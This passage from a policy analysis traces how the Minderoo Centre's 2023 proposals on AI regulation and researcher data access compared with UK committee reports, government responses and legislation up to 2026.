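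The centre then coordinated a letter to the Secretary of State, dated 13 June 2023 and signed by twenty academics and campaigners. They included Sir David King, a former government chief scientific adviser, and Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics. At that point, the Bill required Ofcom only to report within two years on how and to what extent researchers could obtain data. The signatories backed amendments from Lord Bethell, Lord Clement-Jones and Lord Knight that would let approved independent researchers see platforms' internal data and make the companies follow a code of practice.

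The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Data access in the Online Safety Bill* (2023) argued that without data access for researchers, regulators would be asking companies to "mark their own homework" or asking taxpayers to fund more staff to check it. Its warning of a "brain-drain" to the EU, where the Digital Services Act already provided for access, was a weaker argument because the letter gave no figures for researchers leaving or planning to leave.

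Privacy is the most serious objection to giving researchers access to platform data. People who post on a platform have not agreed to take part in a study, and removing their names does not always conceal who they are. The University of Cambridge had particular reason to take this seriously because Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist there, collected data on millions of Facebook users through an app in the 2010s, and his company passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Companies also have commercial objections, because internal data could reveal trade secrets or show attackers how a service is protected.

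The June letter answered all this briefly, saying that Ofcom had the expertise to protect privacy and intellectual property. It also suggested that Ofcom borrow from a European code on sharing data lawfully, which researchers had agreed and most platforms were signing. Reset, one of the groups behind the amendments, gave more detail in its *Civil Society Briefing OSB Data Access*. The code of practice would include vetting for researchers, and its main concerns would be personal data, confidential information and the security of services. Ofcom would have to work with the Information Commissioner. Vetting would probably have made a case like Kogan's less likely, but it cannot guarantee what researchers do with data once they have it.

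The centre's position on access is slightly at odds with its evidence on web scraping. It doubted that people expect AI developers to use their posts, but people may not expect academics to use them either. However, data protection law makes special provision for research, subject to safeguards. Glenster relied on that provision in asking the ICO for guidance to help independent researchers study generative AI models before and after release. Such guidance could stop companies from using data protection law as an excuse to refuse access, but it could not force them to share anything.

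Parliament passed the Online Safety Act without the amendments. The centre continued to ask for access for researchers, calling for "enforceable regulation" in its March 2024 evidence on disinformation and for a better access framework in *Harmful by Design*.

The law has since moved considerably closer to that request. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the Online Safety Act to let the government require companies to share data on "online safety matters" with researchers, but researchers have no right to any data until ministers make detailed rules. According to *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, an article on the technology-industry policy blog Project DISCO, officials still had to turn the power into practical proposals and consult on them. The article described the power's scope as potentially very broad and the EU's attempt to implement similar rules as "fraught".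 Even a broad power over online safety data may not let researchers examine a generative AI model before its release, which the centre had asked the ICO to support.

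## What committees and the government took up

Researchers' access to data is the area where the law has come closest to what the centre asked for, but dozens of other organisations had asked for it too. The effect of any one submission is hard to judge, because a committee that hears from a hundred organisations is bound to agree with some of them, whether or not their evidence influenced it.

Four findings are easy to confuse:

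- Publication: the committee accepted the document and put it on its website. This shows that the document met the committee's rules, and not much else.
- Citation: a report quotes the evidence or refers to it in a footnote. Someone drafting the report used it, perhaps only for an example.
- Resemblance: a recommendation is similar to something the centre requested. The committee may have got the idea from somebody else or thought of it independently.
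- Documented change: a letter, minute or ministerial statement shows that the evidence led someone to change a decision.

In the policy section of its 2023–24 annual report, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy listed letters, submissions and meetings, but did not claim that any of them had changed a decision.

### The Science Committee's interim report

The Science Committee published the centre's January 2023 evidence as GAI0032 but did not cite it in its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, or in its May 2024 final report. Both reports mention Minderoo only in the list of written evidence at the back. Neither mentions Glenster or Neff anywhere, including in the footnotes and the list of witnesses.

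The committee received more than 100 submissions and had questioned 33 witnesses by the end of the inquiry. The footnotes to the interim report cite 26 of the 103 submissions on the evidence list, so about three quarters went uncited. MPs and their staff may still have read the uncited submissions and learned from them.

The committee cited one Cambridge research group on the complicated supply chains behind AI systems and another Cambridge-led group on general-purpose models. It also questioned Mihaela van der Schaar, a Cambridge professor of machine learning. It often used a written submission for one specific point, as when it cited Connected by Data on racial bias in insurance pricing.

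The idea of researcher access is hard to trace to one source. The centre had asked the committee for a statutory code on researcher access. The committee mentioned a similar proposal, for a law giving researchers access to data held by large technology companies, but attributed it to the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had also sent a witness. The committee did not recommend the law and presented it mainly as a way to help more organisations develop AI, whereas the centre wanted outsiders to be able to check what companies were doing.

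If the centre influenced anything, it was most likely the committee's call for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the parliamentary session that began in November 2023. The centre had asked for a statute seven months earlier. But the two proposals have little in common beyond the need for legislation. The committee suggested only one provision for its bill, a duty on regulators to have regard to the white paper's principles, which was the government's own idea. Glenster had rejected that duty as inadequate in June. The centre sent that response three weeks before the committee agreed its report on 19 July, but sent it to the government rather than to the committee.

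The committee's reasons for wanting a bill also differed from the centre's. The centre was mainly concerned with whether anyone could enforce the rules. The committee pointed out that ministers had already said they might legislate for this duty, and that after the coming general election a new law was unlikely before late 2025, by which time the EU's AI Act might have become the standard that everyone followed.

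The committee was closer to the government's position on the structure of regulation. It called the reliance on existing regulators "a sensible starting point" because new bodies take time to set up. The centre's proposed ombudsman would probably have been a new body.

The committee asked the government to review gaps in regulators' powers. A thorough review might have found that people treated unfairly by AI systems had no cheap way to get compensation, which would have helped the centre's case. The committee also thought its concerns might require a stronger central coordinating function than the white paper proposed. That resembles the centre's request for central functions with clear mandates, but techUK and RELX had also argued for better coordination, and the committee cited both.

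The government rejected the committee's call for a bill, so any influence the centre's evidence had on that recommendation did not lead to a law. In its November 2023 reply, the government said it did not want to rush to legislate while it was still learning about the risks. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, told the committee in December that there would be no AI bill before the election, although she said "every Government will have to legislate eventually".

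### The final report

In its final report in May 2024, the committee no longer asked for a bill straight away. It wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers and companies' voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

The report contains several recommendations that resemble the centre's requests, some of them more closely than the AI bill did.

| The centre's request | The committee's recommendation, May 2024 | Resemblance |
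|---|---|---|
| A binding law for organisations that develop or use AI | Be ready to legislate if the current approach fails | Weak |
| Explanations for regulators and individuals | Accept that some models will stay unexplainable, and give priority to testing their outputs | Partly opposed |
| Published risk assessments | Independent testing before deployment, and regular publication of statistics on bias | Fairly close, but mostly about bias |
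| An ombudsman who can fine organisations and award compensation | Human review of decisions that affect people's rights, and a right to challenge them | Partial |
| Duties on developers as well as users | Guidance on who is liable for harm, with liability set by statute where appropriate | Fairly close |
| Central functions with clear mandates and resources | A steering committee that can direct regulators where necessary, and more money for regulators | Close |
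| A statutory code on researchers' access to data | A possible National Data Bank, giving AI startups access to anonymised public data | Different purpose |

In 2023 Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, told the committee that it was "a counsel of despair" to treat unexplainable AI as inevitable. The committee disagreed a year later, deciding that total explainability was impossible for many models. It told regulators to concentrate on testing what those models produce, while still trying to establish how they produce it.

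Testing outputs works well for some purposes. A regulator can send a lender's model thousands of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnicity and see whether the decisions change, without understanding how the model works internally. But an applicant would not learn from this test why the lender refused her, and she would not necessarily have learned it under the centre's proposed duty either. An organisation can usually meet that duty even when its model is a "black box", so the two positions are more compatible than they look, and a good law would probably require both the duty and output testing.

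The committee's view was closer to the Minderoo Centre's on how people can challenge algorithmic decisions. It said that trained people should always review these decisions in areas such as insurance and recruitment, and that anyone affected should be able to challenge them through a process that was also "human-centred". This would help the woman whose car hire was refused, if the company's fraud check counted as such a decision, but it would not get her compensation.

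The government had announced £10 million to help regulators deal with AI. An equal split among the 14 regulators it had asked to publish their plans would give each about £714,000. The committee calculated that each share was roughly 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in the UK, and called the total "clearly insufficient". Its footnotes show that it relied on the chief executive of Ofcom and the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethical standards, for evidence that regulators needed money. The centre had made a related point about the central functions, but the committee had better-placed witnesses on regulators' funding.

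Regulators had become much more prominent in the evidence by this stage. The final report cites only about ten of the inquiry's written submissions, four of them from regulators: the Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority, the ICO and Ofcom. The centre's evidence was sixteen months old and predated the white paper, so the committee had less reason to cite it.

The committee also asked the government to specify what would trigger legislation, and suggested criteria such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. It wanted ministers to report to Parliament every quarter on whether the criteria had been met. Such criteria suit the most advanced models but would miss most of the harms the centre wanted a law to address, because a recruitment filter or a fraud check can harm people while using very little computing power.

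The reply came after the general election, from a Labour government. Parliament published it on 10 January 2025 as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *1st Special Report* (2025), more than seven months after the committee's report rather than the usual two.

### The House of Lords inquiry

The House of Lords ran its own inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the inquiry examined what needed to happen over the next one to three years and stopped taking written evidence on 5 September 2023. Its witnesses included Google DeepMind, the German developer Aleph Alpha and Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI.

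The centre is not listed as a witness in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024. With no submission from the centre to compare it with, the report cannot be counted as a result of the centre's evidence.

Around this time, the centre published a policy brief on generative AI with the University of Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy and ai@cam, the university's AI programme. They described measures the UK could take immediately to become a leader in applying AI safely, responsibly and ethically. Committee members and staff read widely, so a brief can reach them without being submitted. But showing that this one influenced the peers would require a citation or some other record, not just similar recommendations.

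The peers' recommendations are similar in some ways to the centre's 2023 proposals. The peers wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. The centre's mandatory safety-by-design has the same purpose but would apply to a much wider range of products, and earlier, while a company is still deciding how to build a system. A test can show that a finished model gives dangerous answers, but by then the problem may be expensive to fix.

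The peers also called for accredited standards and common methods of auditing AI. These would strengthen the centre's proposal for published risk assessments, because an accredited auditor could check that a company's assessment was honest, provided the company could not choose the most lenient auditor.

Their third relevant proposal was for the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms, to review who should be liable when a language model causes harm. The centre had directly proposed a remedy, an ombudsman who could award compensation. A review is slower, but it might have established how much a software developer should pay when its customer uses the software to make a bad decision, which the centre had left open.

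However, the peers disagreed with the centre on the main issue. They thought language models were still too new and uncertain for extensive legislation aimed at them. They broadly supported the white paper's approach but complained that the government was setting up the central functions too slowly.

In May 2024 the Science Committee quoted the Lords report on how poorly large language models are understood. Neither Science Committee report cites the centre's evidence in a comparable way. The Lords committee was also able to follow up its recommendations. Its chair wrote to Donelan on 2 May 2024 and received a reply two weeks later.

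### The government's response to the white paper consultation

The government published its response to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024, four days after the Lords report and more than seven months after the centre sent in its views. It rejected the centre's main request by keeping the principles non-statutory, arguing that this offered "critical adaptability" while it was still developing its approach.

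Some of the details were more favourable. UK Parliament's copy of the Science Committee's final report sets out what the government promised:

- a steering committee of government representatives and key regulators
- a review of gaps in regulators' powers
- £10 million for regulators to build up their expertise in AI
- initial guidance for regulators on applying the principles
- a requirement for government departments to publish information about the algorithmic tools they use to support decisions.

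The centre had asked for several similar measures, including better-resourced coordination and more transparency. But the white paper had already proposed central functions and guidance for regulators, and the Science Committee had asked for the review of powers. The transparency requirement is the most concrete of the five, though at first it applied only to government departments, so a bank or a car hire company would not have to publish anything.

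The government also said when it might introduce binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It would have to find that existing measures were no longer adequate, that voluntary ones would not work well enough and that its current legal powers could not deal with the risks. It would also need to have identified a targeted intervention. Even if these demanding conditions were met, the law would cover a handful of developers, while the centre also wanted duties on the many organisations that use AI.

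The influence of consultation responses is especially hard to trace because governments tend to summarise them in groups. On liability, for example, the government acknowledged that many respondents wanted it to intervene further, and promised to take expert advice. The centre had asked for duties on developers, so it may have been one of those respondents.

Neff's consultation meetings with the Secretary of State and officials in January 2024 are better evidence of access than of influence. The government published its response within about five weeks of the meetings. Ministers could still have changed the document at that stage, but they were unlikely to replace a voluntary system with a statutory one, and they kept the voluntary system. Nothing published shows that they made any smaller change because of what Neff told them.

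Glenster and others from the university met the Shadow Secretary of State, Peter Kyle, in the same month. Kyle took over the department when Labour won the election that July. The centre says the meeting was about Cambridge's capacity in AI, and nothing suggests that they discussed a new law. Neff's contact with officials continued. *AI Seminar Summary Note March 2024* (2024) lists Neff alongside two senior members of the department's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and academics from Oxford, Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute.

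These contacts suggest that officials thought Neff was worth hearing. That is useful to a research centre, and it may affect policy without being cited. The contacts could equally mean that the department wanted to show it had consulted critics before going ahead with its plan.

### The disinformation inquiries

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy never reported on defending democracy, so the centre's suggestions to it, such as secure funding for fact-checkers, received no official verdict.

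In July 2025 the Science Committee concluded its inquiry into social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms. It found that the Online Safety Act did not protect the public adequately from misinformation, and that platforms' dependence on advertising encouraged them to promote engaging content whether or not it was true. The centre had made much the same argument about business models in its evidence, but so had many other critics of social media over the previous decade, so the similarity is a weak sign that the centre influenced the committee.

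The committee went further than the centre, which had pointed to voluntary international declarations. The committee wanted a new body to regulate digital advertising, which might change how platforms make money, and new legislation to cover generative AI platforms. When the government replied that autumn, it accepted many of the committee's concerns but did not commit to either proposal.

### AI legislation by 2026

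The change of government in 2024 initially looked promising for supporters of a statute. In the King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for legislation, Labour said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. This went further than the Conservatives' conditional offer but was much narrower than the centre's proposal. It would have applied to only a few companies, and it did not cover complaints, compensation or the ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions about people.

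Parliament had still not passed a general AI law when peers debated the subject in June 2026. Regulators were applying their existing powers, as the white paper had proposed three years earlier. Lord Holmes was still arguing for an AI bill, but a backbench peer's bill rarely becomes law without government support.

The most relevant new statute is the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Its power over platform data goes some way towards what the centre wanted, but the Act also loosens limits on automated decisions. That makes the complaint procedure the centre wanted, which is still missing, more important.

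Parliament was still examining AI in early 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights ended its hearings on the subject by questioning Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI since September 2025, according to UK Parliament's transcript. A committee or minister could still use the centre's 2023 proposals to draft a wider law, but the proposals would need a good deal of work first.
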